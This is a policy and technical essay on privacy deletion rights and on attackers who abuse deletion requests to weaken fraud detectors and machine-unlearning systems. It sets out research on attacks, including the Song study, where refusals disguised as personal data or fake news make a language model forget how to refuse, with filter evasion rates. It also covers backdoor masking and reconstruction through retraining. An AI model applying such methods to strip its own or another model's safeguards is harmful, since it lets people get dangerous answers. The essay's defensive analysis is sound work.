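A broker that keeps data under an exemption can use it only for the exempt purpose. The Act, whose text is available from the legal database Counsel Stack, specifically prohibits using that data for marketing. A broker that serves advertisers and fraud teams from one database therefore has to separate the two uses before it can rely on the security exemption.

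The exemption appears weaker for information a broker obtains after deleting a person's data. The Act then bars the broker from selling new information about that person unless sections 1798.145 or 1798.146 of the Civil Code permit the sale. Those sections cover matters such as legal duties, credit reporting and medical data, but the security exemption is in section 1798.105(d), which this part of the Act doesn't mention. Read literally, the Act would let a broker keep someone's old address for fraud checks but would often bar it from selling their new address after they move. The files that fraud teams buy would then slowly go out of date. The agency's regulation requires brokers to screen new data before selling it but doesn't specify whether sales for fraud checks are an exception.

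### The dispute over fraud protection

Industry groups warned that the Delete Act would weaken fraud protection. Business groups later made a similar argument against SB 923, a 2026 bill that extended the CCPA's ordinary deletion right. *SB 923 (Becker) Consumer Privacy Requests* (2026) is a letter from CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, co-signed by associations of banks, advertisers and technology companies. It argues that businesses get important warnings from outside sources, such as alerts about stolen passwords or suspicious account activity, and that these warnings protect the same people who ask for deletion.

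The letter accepts that the existing exemptions "presumably apply". It complains that a business can't be sure they do, so the business must either delete useful fraud data or risk a claim that it ignored the request. The letter gives no example of a fraud that succeeded because a business had deleted such data.

The Act's fines could lead a cautious broker to delete too much. A broker can be fined $200 per request per day for wrongly keeping data, but the Act sets no fine for deleting data the broker could have kept. But a broker that earns money from fraud checks has a strong commercial reason to claim the exemption.

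Privacy advocates worry that brokers will claim exemptions too freely and that outsiders won't be able to tell. The Assembly committee's analysis describes the breadth of the CCPA's exemptions as a remaining loophole. In The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026), reporters asked users to help test whether brokers comply.

### Whether a broker must name its exemption

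Secondary sources disagree on whether a broker that declines a deletion request reports its reason. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse says the broker must report the denial and identify the specific provision it relied on, but Tobin says the reporting system has no field for a reason.

Tobin is right about individual requests. Under the agency's regulation, a broker uploads the request's identifier and one of the four codes. Neither the agency nor the person learns from this report which exemption the broker used.

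Privacy Rights Clearinghouse is partly right about yearly totals. *Civil Code section 1798.99.85* (Public.Law) requires each broker to publish statistics for the previous calendar year in its privacy policy by 1 July. These must include the number of requests in which each provision of sections 1798.145 and 1798.146 allowed the broker to keep data. The law requires no such breakdown for section 1798.105(d), so a request refused for security reasons is counted only in a general total for exempt information. The first yearly figures to include DROP requests are due by July 2027, and brokers will not have to show in them how often they relied on the security exemption.

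Partial exemptions are even harder to see. A broker may use "Record exempted" only if it keeps all of a person's data. If it deletes the person's marketing profile but keeps a fraud file, it reports "Record deleted". The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Text of Proposed Regulations* (2026), an August draft, would make this rule explicit.

This secrecy helps detectors, because a fraudster who sees "Record deleted" can't tell whether the broker still has a fraud file on them, and so can't use the codes to find out which checks they would now pass. Tobin suggests that brokers report a broad category of exemption, which would help people check refusals without revealing the facts behind them. But a fraudster would still learn from the category that a broker had kept their data for security reasons.

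Audits could settle whether a broker applied an exemption correctly without telling the requester anything. From 2028, every broker must have an independent audit every three years. The draft regulations would require auditors to test the broker's use of exemptions, and would not let them rely mainly on its managers' word. The first reports would be due by November 2028. The agency can demand to see an audit report, but the Act doesn't require the broker to publish it.

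### SB 923 and suppression lists

Until the end of 2026, the CCPA's ordinary deletion right covers only information that a business collected from the person. It does not cover a buyer's complaint about a seller or a risk score bought from another company. Under SB 923, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 27 September 2026, the right will cover information about a person from any source starting on 1 January 2027. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) describes this change as closing a loophole.

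Fraud teams will need the security exemption for data they could previously keep without it. The exemption hasn't changed, according to Sourcepoint's *California's 2027 Privacy Bills Explained (SB 923, SB 690, and AB 2561)* (2026). A marketplace can still keep buyers' complaints about a fraudulent seller, but it must now be able to show that it reasonably needs them.

SB 923 also allows suppression lists. A business can comply with a deletion request for data from outside sources by keeping a record of the request and the minimum data needed to keep the information deleted. It can't use that data for anything else. A suppression list therefore can't serve as a block list, even if both contain the same hashed phone number. A shop that wants to recognise a banned customer needs a separate record that it can justify on security grounds.

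A badly designed suppression list could weaken a detector. Suppose a shop buys estimates of its customers' incomes for marketing and alerts about their stolen passwords. A customer asks for deletion, and the shop adds her to its suppression list. If its software then discards all new data about her, it will also discard any new alert that her password has been stolen. The law doesn't require this, because the shop can keep information that it reasonably needs for security, but the software has to distinguish the alerts from the marketing data. SB 923 does not specify how often a business must screen incoming data or how long it must keep the list.

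Business groups wanted another option, which would let a business keep data from outside sources if it used the data only for exempt purposes. Sourcepoint counts sixteen states that allow this. The objection in the Assembly committee's analysis was that California's voters had approved both a right to have data deleted and a right to stop its sale, and that one can't replace the other. The final law does not include this option.

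### Personal information inside AI models

Under Assembly Bill 1008, a 2024 amendment to the CCPA, California's definition of personal information expressly includes information in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The amendment has applied since January 2025. A company therefore can't refuse a deletion request merely because the data is now in a model's weights. As under the GDPR, a language model that can repeat someone's address is more clearly covered than a fraud detector that returns only a score.

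The amendment does not require retraining, unlearning or any other method. The security exemption also applies to data in a model, so a company could argue that it reasonably needs to leave a detector's weights unchanged. Even when no exemption applies, the DROP regulation lets a broker meet a deletion request without erasing the data, by removing its link to the person or combining it into totals. The broker could therefore keep some training data in a form that no longer identifies anyone.

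Data that a broker has already sold is harder to trace. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)* explains that brokers must now disclose, when they register, whether they have shared data with developers of generative AI. The public can then see which brokers have done so, but the disclosure does not remove anyone's data from a model.

### Other states and India

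Virginia's privacy law, which many other states have copied, lists more kinds of misuse than California's. It does not restrict a company's ability to prevent, detect or respond to security incidents, identity theft, fraud, harassment, malicious or deceptive activities, or any illegal activity. Colorado's wording is almost the same. Both states require the company's use of the data to be necessary and proportionate. Their exceptions apply to the whole law, while California's section 1798.105(d) applies only to deletion.

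India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 requires a company to erase data on request unless it still needs the data for the purpose it specified or to comply with a law. A separate exception removes the right to erasure when a company processes data "in the interest of prevention, detection, investigation or prosecution" of an offence or a breach of Indian law. This exception is broader than California's in one respect, because it does not mention security or require proportionality. But it requires a possible breach of the law, and a customer who only breaks a shop's refund rules may not have broken the law. Most companies' duties under the Act begin in May 2027, according to the timetable India's government published in November 2025.

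## Checking requests before acting on them

When no exemption lets a controller keep the data, it has to act on a deletion request. But it can first check who sent the request, whether the data was ever in the training set, whether the content looks designed to do damage, and whether the request is part of a larger pattern. The table shows how much each check helps against the four routes.

| Check | Erasing records | Choosing true data | Submitting altered data | Planting data |
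|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Stops impostors only | Stops claims to other people's data | No | No, if the attacker controls the accounts |
| Membership of the training set | No | No | Yes, if the controller unlearns its own copy | No |
| Content | No | Only for some kinds of text | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Pattern | Sometimes | Sometimes, if a group is involved | Sometimes | Sometimes |

### Who is asking

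An identity check can stop a criminal who wants to erase a customer's history before using the customer's stolen identity. It doesn't stop the banned seller, who really is the person whose data the marketplace holds. People who use their own accounts to delete carefully chosen data, or data they planted, also pass the check.

California's privacy regulator, the CPPA (2026), requires businesses to compare what a requester tells them with information they already hold before asking for more. If the requester has no account, the business needs a "reasonable" or "reasonably high" degree of certainty about who they are, depending on how sensitive the data is and how much harm a wrongful deletion would do. Matching two reliable details may be enough for the lower standard, while the higher one may take three, plus a declaration signed under penalty of perjury. A request to delete browsing history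 may need only the lower standard, while one to delete family photographs may need the higher.

A requester who has an account must log in again before the business deletes anything. If the business suspects fraudulent activity on the account, it must hold the request until further checks show that the request is genuine. The hold matters because a thief who has taken over an account can often look up the answers to simpler questions, such as a shop asking for a recent purchase that appears in the order history.

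The regulations list several factors that justify a stricter check, including the harm a wrongful deletion would do to the consumer and the likelihood that criminals would want the data. They do not list harm to other people from a weaker detector, so a marketplace could not easily use its fraud model's need for the data to justify asking every requester for a passport.

### Penalties for asking too much

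CPPA's *Enforcement Advisory No. 2024-01* (April 2024) warned that some businesses were demanding excessive information from people who used their privacy rights. In one example, a business holds only names and email addresses and receives deletion requests from those addresses. The business should consider whether demanding a driver's license to delete an email address is disproportionate. If it also stores the person's photographs and documents, a stricter check may be reasonable, such as a code the person must request and confirm.

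The closest enforcement case concerns Todd Snyder, a clothing retailer that agreed in 2025 to pay $345,178. According to Kelley Drye's *California Privacy Agency Continues Enforcement Spree with Todd Snyder Settlement*, the retailer had demanded a government identity document even for requests that a business may verify, including deletion requests. The law firm Mintz (2025) reports that the regulator contrasted this with the retailer's website, where customers could buy without showing identification.

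Two other cases mainly involved people who wanted a company to stop selling their data. A business is generally not allowed to verify identity for these opt-out requests, because a false one does little harm. Honda paid $632,500 in March 2025 for faults that included asking for too much identifying information (CPPA, 2025). The data broker LocateSmarter agreed to pay $116,490 in August 2026, according to the law firm Finnegan. LocateSmarter had asked for a full name, a postal address and the last four digits of a Social Security number.

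All three companies had other faults. LocateSmarter had failed to register as a broker, for example, and Honda had shared data with advertising companies without producing the necessary contracts. The fines therefore don't show what an overly strict check on deletion requests would cost by itself. In Europe, Article 12(6) of the GDPR similarly lets a controller ask for additional proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking.

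### Whether the data was in the training set

A membership check compares the data submitted in a deletion request with the data the controller trained on. It is meant to catch altered data, which can damage a model when an approximate unlearning method uses the requester's version.

The simplest check compares exact hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files. Ma and colleagues describe a service that holds no training data but has a table of hashes that the developer prepared before handing over the model. If the hash of a submitted file isn't in the table, the service rejects the request. This blocks altered images, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash.

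Harmless changes also produce a different hash. Many apps recompress a photograph when someone sends or saves it, and JPEG compression discards a little detail each time, even at its highest quality setting. A person who has only a recompressed copy of the photograph they uploaded would fail the check.

Huang and colleagues tested six schemes that tolerate small differences. Each measures how far a submitted image is from the nearest stored one and rejects it if the distance exceeds a threshold:

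- average hashing, perceptual hashing, difference hashing and wavelet hashing, which reduce an image to a rough fingerprint that changes little when the image does;
- LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look;
- pixel distance, which compares the images directly and so requires a full copy of the training data.

The researchers tested each scheme on hostile and honest versions of 100 CIFAR images. The hostile versions contained changes designed to damage the model, while the honest versions were recompressed at various quality settings. They scored each scheme by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen hostile image lies further from the stored data than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect scheme scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

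When the attacker could change the images without limit, most schemes scored above 0.7. Keeping the changes small made the attack only slightly less effective, but most schemes then failed. Scores often fell well below 0.5, which means the hostile images were usually closer to the originals than the honest ones were. LPIPS was highly effective against unlimited changes but the weakest of the six schemes against small ones. None of the schemes could filter out the slightly altered images without also rejecting many honest requests.

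Reversing the rule to reject the closest matches wouldn't work either. It would reject requests from people who had kept the original file, and an attacker could evade it by making slightly larger changes.

If the provider looks up its own copy, as Huang and colleagues propose, it doesn't have to tell malicious changes from harmless ones, because a recompressed photograph and a maliciously altered one both lead to the same stored original. Ma and colleagues mention a simpler version in which the requester supplies only the record's index number, so there is no image to alter.

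The lookup doesn't help against the other three routes, because there the stored copy is exactly what the attacker wants gone.

### Requests that contain only a name

A deletion request may concern something a language model has learned about a person, and the provider may have no single stored file to match it to. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes letting requesters supply just a name, or a name and a short description if several people share the name. The provider then builds the forget set by questioning the model.

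The provider asks the model about the person several times and gives each person, place or work in the answers a score equal to the share of answers that mention it. The provider discards items with low scores as noise, then asks about each remaining item in connection with the person. It turns the resulting map of linked items into two sets of questions. Every answer in the forget set is the person's name. The other set, whose answers are the names of related people or things, is used to preserve the model's information about them.

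With this design, people don't have to upload sensitive information again to have it forgotten, but the provider still has to check that the requester is entitled to have that name forgotten.

The unlearning itself can still do damage. The researchers tested their method on a benchmark about famous people, using several ways of updating the model. The table shows results for plain gradient ascent and for negative preference optimisation, which trains the model away from the answers in the forget set. Higher scores mean the model knows more.

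| What the test measured | Before unlearning | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the named person | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Knowledge of related subjects | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| General trivia | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.16–0.17 |

The update that removed the most knowledge of the named person also removed much of the model's other knowledge. Forget sets built from outside sources such as Wikipedia led to similar losses in some settings, so the provider's choice of text wasn't the only cause. An attacker could still exploit this weakness by choosing which names to submit, as in the attack in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*.

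### Whether the content looks crafted

A provider that accepts text from requesters can also inspect that text. Song and colleagues studied requests meant to make a language model forget how to refuse. The submitted text contained refusals, such as a polite statement that the model can't help. Unlearning them made the model more willing to answer dangerous questions.

The researchers first tried filters that check for a legitimate reason to unlearn a text, such as personal details, fake news or copyrighted writing. They then disguised the refusals by blending them with such material. Between 97% and 100% of the disguised texts passed because they contained the material the filters were designed to detect. After a small Llama model unlearned the texts disguised with personal details, the share of harmful prompts it answered unsafely rose from 7% to as much as 61%. A larger language model asked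 to check for personal details approved every text.

Song and colleagues then built a filter that detects the refusals themselves. They trained a small language model to distinguish refusals from Wikipedia summaries, and later added disguised refusals to its training data. The next table shows the filter's recall on refusals from the Llama model.

| What the hostile text contained | First filter | Improved filter |
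|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 100% | 100% |
| Refusals with personal details | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Refusals with more varied personal details | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Refusals with fake news | 71.5% | 84.7% |
| Refusals with copyrighted writing | 70.1% | 89.2% |
| Average | 85.6% | 92.7% |

The examples given to the improved filter included refusals disguised with fake news about COVID-19, but nothing from the sources used in the test. It still missed about 15% of the refusals hidden in other fake news. At that rate, nearly 80 of roughly 500 hostile texts would get through. In a separate test, 50 hostile texts were enough to raise the rate of unsafe answers about fivefold on average. The texts that get past the filter might do less damage than average, since their refusals may be more diluted.

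The filter worked better on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, where it caught at least 97.7% of each kind. GPT-4o's refusals were more repetitive, with 56 different wordings among 517, compared with 345 among 509 for Llama. Song and colleagues simulated unlearning through OpenAI's service for customising models. Without the filter, the hostile texts raised the rate of unsafe answers from 7.7% to as much as 17.0%. With the filter, the rate reached 8.7% in the two cases where enough texts got through for the service to accept them.

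Song and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate, the share of honest requests that the filter would wrongly flag. Their harmless examples were encyclopedia summaries and fake news, which rarely contain refusals, though real conversations often do. Someone might ask a chatbot about an overdose, get a refusal, and later want the conversation deleted because it is painful or embarrassing. The filter could easily mistake that request for an attack.

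The filter is also specific to refusals. It wouldn't detect a fraudster's request to delete genuine payments, or a request to delete a mask of ordinary, correctly labelled images.

### Fifty hostile requests among 100,000

Even a low false-positive rate can affect many people when attacks are rare. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 requests, 50 of them hostile, and its filter has the 92.7% recall that Song and colleagues measured and a false-positive rate of 2%, a figure invented for this example.

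| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Honest requests | 1,999 | 97,951 | 99,950 |
| Total | 2,045 | 97,955 | 100,000 |

The filter catches 46 attackers and wrongly flags about 2,000 honest people, so about one flag in 44 is correct. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each flagged request, reviewing them all takes about 510 hours, or nearly 13 weeks of full-time work. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one honest request in 2,200.

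The harm to the right of deletion depends on how the provider handles flagged requests. If it rejects them all, 2,000 people lose a legal right. If it asks everyone flagged for an identity document, many may give up, and attackers who use their own names can still provide one.

A provider might see the resulting drop in requests as a sign that the check deters attackers, but a regulator could see it as a sign that the check puts off honest people. When CalPrivacy, California's privacy regulator, fined LocateSmarter, its executive director noted that "a mere handful of consumers" had submitted opt-out requests (CalPrivacy, 2026). InfoLawGroup's *Practical Lessons for All Businesses From a Recent CalPrivacy Action* explains that the regulator treated the low number as evidence that the company's demands were the obstacle.

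Extra checks would also add to the difficulties people already face when they make personal data requests. Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data* found that a quarter of companies and a third of data brokers failed to fulfil personal data requests under state privacy laws.

For attacks on approximate unlearning, a provider can reduce this burden by deleting everyone's stored data straight away and holding back only the flagged text from the unlearning update until someone has reviewed it. An honest person whose text is flagged then waits longer for the model to change but gets their conversation erased on time. This doesn't work for the banned seller's request, because deleting the stored record is itself the attack.

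### Whether many requests form a pattern

Some attacks can be detected only by looking at several requests together. Suppose 1% of a marketplace's training examples are fraudulent, and in one quarter it receives requests to delete 2,000 examples. If the requesters were typical customers, about 20 of those examples would be fraudulent. If 400 are fraudulent, a group may be trying to remove examples of one kind of fraud from the training set, even though each request looks ordinary.

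Timing can also help when checking a request from a single person. If a buyer asks a shop for erasure just after receiving an expensive order and before the deadline for disputing the payment, the shop could check whether it still needs the delivery record.

Neither pattern proves bad intent. People wrongly flagged for fraud have a stronger reason than most to want their data deleted, and news of a data leak can prompt many honest people to request deletion in the same week. A pattern is therefore a better reason to check whether an exemption applies than to refuse the requests. Refusing them as abusive would require evidence of intent.

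Large batches are also normal, because Californians can authorise an agent, such as a privacy company, to send requests for them, and one agent may act for thousands of people. A business can ask the agent for each person's signed permission, and can ask each person to verify their identity or confirm that they gave permission. It can't make people resubmit the request themselves, insist on a power of attorney, or charge for verification. One of the regulator's complaints against Honda was that it made it difficult for people to use agents.

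A fraud ring could hide its deletion requests in a batch that an agent submits on behalf of many customers. Contacting each person would expose an agent who had invented customers or acted without their permission, but members of the ring would confirm that the requests were theirs.

Limiting the size of each batch may not be enough. Song and colleagues found that the damage to refusals tended to grow over repeated deletion requests of only 30 texts each. Unsafe answers still rose about sixfold on average when hostile texts were mixed with ten times as many harmless ones. A provider would have to look for patterns across several updates.

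California law makes it harder to find fraud rings by comparing deletion requests over time. The CPPA requires businesses to keep records of these requests for at least 24 months, but businesses may use the records only to review and improve how they comply with the law, which may not include searching them for fraud. If a business collects extra details to verify someone's identity, it can also use them to prevent fraud, but it must delete them as soon as practical after handling the request. To spot a group that spreads its requests over a year, a marketplace would probably need a separate record that it can justify under the security exemption.

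## Building detectors that lose little when data is deleted

A hostile deletion request can pass every check if real people are asking to have their own data deleted. Closer inspection may not help, since *From Anchors to Supervision* cites research suggesting that auditing the forget set can miss a well-hidden attack. An operator that must grant such a request can still limit the damage by choosing a robust unlearning method and testing the new detector before using it.

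### Retraining and approximate updates

*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, from July 2025, classifies attackers by how many examples they can have deleted, how much of the training set they can choose from, and what they know about the model and its training data.

The researchers began with a weak attacker who deletes images at random. They removed 5% to 30% of the training images from three benchmarks and compared four methods:

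- Full retraining lost almost no accuracy, even when 30% of the images were gone.
- SISA, with three shards, lost accuracy steadily as the shards shrank.
- Influence unlearning, the curvature-based approach that Thakur and colleagues speed up, left accuracy on CIFAR-10 anywhere from 16% to 94%, depending on its settings and the share deleted. The original model scored 95%.
- Fisher unlearning adds noise to the weights, scaled by how strongly the model's predictions depend on each one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, after a 5% deletion.

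Approximate methods did even worse when the researchers chose the images deliberately. On handwritten digits, using influence unlearning to remove 25 images of a single digit left accuracy at 90%. Removing the 25 images with the worst model scores instead cut accuracy to 12%, while a model retrained without those images reached 98.7%.

Retraining is therefore the safest of these methods, but it can't protect a detector from someone who knows the data and can delete a lot of it. The best-informed requester in Cianfarani and Cohen's experiments reduced a fully retrained model to 62.7%.

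Some approximate methods have a mathematical guarantee, but it may not cover detection. Thakur and colleagues prove a limit on the error in their weight update, but that limit doesn't apply to the number of intrusions the updated detector will miss.

### Limiting what each deletion can change

Training separate models on separate shards of the data and having them vote can guarantee that changing a particular decision takes at least a certain number of deletions. Ordinary retraining lacks this guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each example to a shard by a hash of its contents, so deleting an example affects only one shard and can change only one model's vote.

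Suppose 70 of 100 models vote that a payment is fraudulent and 30 vote that it is legitimate. Each deletion can switch at most one vote, so 20 deletions can at worst produce a tie. If the operator treats ties as fraud, the attacker needs at least 21. In general, the decision is safe against

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

deletions, where $n_1$ is the number of votes for the winning answer, $n_2$ is the number for the runner-up, and ties go to the winner. This holds however much the attacker knows. It also holds against adaptive requesters, because the method has no random assignment for them to work out, unlike SISA.

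The guarantee is weak on difficult tasks. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the right answer against more than 500 added or deleted training examples on handwritten digits, but only 20 on traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proves a similar guarantee for models trained on overlapping random samples. On handwritten digits, their method guarantees the right answer for 91.1% of test images even if an attacker changes, adds or deletes 100 training examples.

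A guarantee against nine deletions is little use against a group that deletes 2,000 fraud records. More shards would strengthen the guarantee, but Bourtoule and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the number of shards grows, especially on complex tasks. Detection of rare kinds of abuse would suffer most. If an operator spreads 500 examples of one scam at random over 1,000 shards, about 600 of the models will be trained without any examples of it and can outvote the rest.

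*To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) notes that an operator can reduce retraining by arranging shards according to which groups are likely to request deletion. But if the operator puts all examples of one scam in the same shard, the other models may outvote the only model that recognises it.

Differential privacy limits the influence of each record by adding noise during training. For any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible models, the strictest form requires

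$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S]$$

Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, deleting one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.01. For $k$ records, the limit becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$, which is about 2.7 for 100 records. For 2,000 records it is about 485 million, which is no limit in practice. Differential privacy can therefore protect a detector against deletions by one person or a small group, but not by a large fraud ring. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would protect against larger groups but would require more noise, which reduces accuracy.

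Differential privacy is also a poor substitute for deletion. In a later poster, Bourtoule and colleagues argue that using it to comply with a deletion request would require $\varepsilon = 0$, which would mean that the model learned nothing from anyone's data. It is more useful combined with another unlearning method. Some unlearning guarantees hold only for requests that are fixed in advance, and Gupta and colleagues used differential privacy to extend them to adaptive requests, since the noise hides the random choices that an adaptive requester would exploit.

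### Replacing deleted examples

*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* also proposes repairing the model after unlearning, which it calls "healing". The operator holds some real examples out of the original training. When someone has an example deleted, the operator finds the most similar held-out example, called a twin, and trains the model further on the twin and the remaining data.

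To test this, the researchers reserved about 30% of each training set. They unlearned 25 images of one class and then trained the model further for about half the original number of passes through the data. The table shows accuracy with influence unlearning. AFHQ is a benchmark of animal faces.

| Model | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | AFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.0% | 91.5% | 99.3% |
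| Fully retrained | 98.9% | 91.0% | 99.4% |
| After influence unlearning | 90.2% | 80.3% | 91.7% |
| After the best repair | 99.0% | 91.2% | 99.7% |

The repair recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, but the twins often contributed little. On CIFAR-10 and AFHQ, further training on the remaining data alone gave the best result in the table. After the deletion that had reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to 12%, twins raised it to 88% at best, while randomly chosen spare images raised it to 93%.

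Keeping a reserve also works poorly for rare fraud. If a bank has only 2,500 examples of a scheme, leaving 750 of them out of training would weaken its detector immediately.

Similar examples protect a detector against deletions if they are already in the training set. *FUNU* (2025) shows that deleting an example with close neighbours in the remaining data barely changes the model, and proposes skipping the unlearning step for such examples. To weaken the detector, an attacker would have to get the neighbours deleted too, and these may belong to other people.

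This redundancy benefits the operator more than the person who wants to be forgotten. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) found that similar examples can preserve a deleted example's influence even after full retraining. A deletion right doesn't cover other people's data just because it is similar, but an operator who selects such data to restore what the model learned from one person comes close to defeating the purpose of the request. The researchers who proposed healing acknowledge this paradox and describe a use in which unlearning satisfies formal requirements without really removing the knowledge.

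### What retraining can reveal about other people

Cohen and colleagues designed a reconstruction attack against perfect retraining. It uses a dataset of ordinary records and some blank ones marked with a star. A service publishes a noisy answer to one of a numbered set of questions about the ordinary records, and the number of stars determines which one. The noise protects each person as long as the service answers only once.

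The attacker owns the stars and deletes them in stages. After each stage, perfect retraining requires the service to answer the question that matches the number of stars left. No single answer reveals much, but the attacker can combine the answers to reconstruct almost all the ordinary records. In the strongest version of the attack, the service answers many questions at once, so the attacker needs only a few stars.

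Cohen and colleagues propose a different standard, called "undeleted-safe". Someone who knows the first result and the deleted records must be able to simulate all the later results without seeing the remaining data. For example, suppose a service adds some noise to the total of its customers' payments and publishes £10,040. Alice deletes her £50 payment, so the service subtracts it and publishes £9,990. Anyone who knew the first total and Alice's payment could have calculated the second, so it reveals nothing new about the other customers.

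The standard doesn't protect the person who asks for deletion. Anyone who sees both totals learns that Alice paid £50, and a service could meet the standard by ignoring every deletion request, so it has to be used alongside a deletion requirement. The standard also suits simple models built from totals and counts better than large neural networks, where subtracting one person's contribution is much harder.

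An operator can make such attacks harder by processing deletion requests in batches and publishing fewer results. The star attack needs a new answer at each stage, and a detector that only blocks or allows a payment reveals much less than one that shows its score.

### Testing a detector before releasing it

A retrained detector may have lost most of its ability to catch one kind of abuse. An operator could check for this as follows:

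1. Collect deletion requests over a fixed period within the legal deadline, and erase the data that no exemption covers.
2. Leave the old detector running while retraining a copy without the deleted examples.
3. Test both detectors on held-out examples, which neither has trained on, sorted by kind of abuse.
4. Compare recall for each kind against a limit set in advance, such as a fall of five percentage points.
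5. If every kind is within the limit, release the new detector and delete the old one.
6. If not, replace the lost examples or give the remaining ones more weight, then retrain and test again. If the requests also share devices or arrived together, investigate whether a group sent them.

Batching deletion requests also counters an attack described in *FIT to Forget* (2026). The attacker sends a language model's provider a burst of requests, each of which forces another update, until the model loses abilities that nobody asked to remove.

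The next table uses invented numbers to show why the operator has to test each kind of abuse separately. Each column gives the number of cases that a detector classified correctly.

| Kind of payment | Test cases | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 99,000 | 98,010 | 98,050 |
| Stolen card | 900 | 810 | 810 |
| False refund claim | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| Account takeover | 40 | 32 | 8 |
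| Total | 100,000 | 98,900 | 98,916 |

Overall accuracy rises slightly, from 98.90% to 98.92%, because the new detector raises fewer false alarms. Recall for all fraud falls only from 89.0% to 86.6%. But recall on account takeovers falls from 80% to 20%, so a gang that specialises in them now goes undetected four times out of five.

Image experiments show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) deleted half of one group's training images and retrained from scratch. They then tried reweighting, a simple correction that samples the group's remaining images more often during training, so that the group appears as often as before.

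| Benchmark and group | Overall accuracy, before and after retraining | Group accuracy before | Group accuracy after retraining | Group accuracy with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond men | 95.9%, 95.9% | 40.6% | 34.4% | 41.3% |
| FairFace, African Americans aged 20–29 | 57.2%, 56.5% | 71.2% | 58.7% | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds shown on land | 87.7%, 86.5% | 56.6% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

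Reweighting recovered most of the loss on the first two benchmarks and needed no new data. It helped less on Waterbirds, probably because so few of the group's images remained that the network memorised them. A bank with 500 of its 2,500 examples left could count each one five times, but this wouldn't teach the detector about a trick that appeared only in the deleted examples. Reweighting also requires the bank to know which scheme each example belongs to.

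The tests should include kinds of abuse that no request mentioned, because Li and colleagues' requests damaged a language model's knowledge of things they never named. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) made three versions of the image model CLIP forget young women. Two of the methods raised accuracy on older women by about 60 to 71 points, presumably because the models classed many more women as old. A detector that forgets a scam could similarly misclassify it, possibly as legitimate.

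Language models often run in a compressed form with rounded weights, and operators should test that form. *FIT to Forget* notes that rounding can make the original and unlearned weights identical, which undoes the unlearning.

Detection of rare abuse is also the hardest to test. The ransomware dataset that Ferdous and colleagues used has 114 examples of the LockBit family but only eight of BlueSky. If an operator holds back a fifth of the examples for testing, the test set will have one or two BlueSky programs, and one extra miss could halve the measured recall. Retraining several times on the same data would show how much recall varies by chance.

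Held-out test examples may also be personal data, so a fraud ring that has its examples deleted from the training set could have them deleted from the test set too. The operator would then see no fall in recall, because the cases needed to measure it would be gone. Operators can avoid this by testing on cases written by staff, cases generated by a model, or real cases that are exempt from deletion.

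Even a good test set is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because ordinary examples don't contain the attacker's trigger. An operator could run backdoor detection tools again after each deletion, since an attacker's masking examples can hide a backdoor from these tools only while those examples are in the training set.

A failed test doesn't entitle an operator to refuse a deletion request. If the old detector contains personal data and no exemption applies, the operator can't keep using it indefinitely while looking for a better replacement. The procedure is still a proposal, because its parts were tested separately and none of the experiments described here tested the whole procedure against hostile requests.

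### Choosing data for AI safety classifiers

An AI company can make its safety classifiers less vulnerable to deletion requests by training them in advance on data that users can't delete. The table lists this and three other measures.

| Measure | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic or licensed training examples | In use, but not measured against hostile deletion | May miss new kinds of misuse |
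| Separate storage of flagged material | Companies keep flagged material; strict separation by purpose is proposed | Misses abuse that nobody flagged |
| Minimal hashed identifiers | In use elsewhere; proposed here for banned AI accounts | Fails if the person changes their details |
| Several detectors with no shared training data | Voting measured on images; proposed for safety classifiers | More false alarms, and shared blind spots |

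Synthetic examples are the most developed of these measures, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already used them to train classifiers. A company could also generate them to replace deleted conversations. It should write the new examples from a general description of the misuse, because a close paraphrase of a deleted conversation could still contain someone's personal data.

Licensed examples can still be lost to deletion requests, because the licence gives the company permission from whoever supplied the dataset, while the people described in it keep their own deletion rights. Paying writers under contract to invent harmful prompts avoids most of this problem.

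Neither source fully replaces real traffic, where new kinds of misuse first appear. A company could store flagged conversations separately from its general training data, with a stated security purpose and an expiry date. Investigators could then use them even after the user had deleted the originals, as some companies' current retention terms allow. The company would need a separate justification for training a classifier on these conversations.

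A company rarely needs whole conversations to recognise a banned user who returns. It could keep a hashed phone number or payment card number, the reason for the ban and the date it ends. It could retain this record after deleting the account's history, just as the Swedish media company kept an identifier to prevent repeated free trials.

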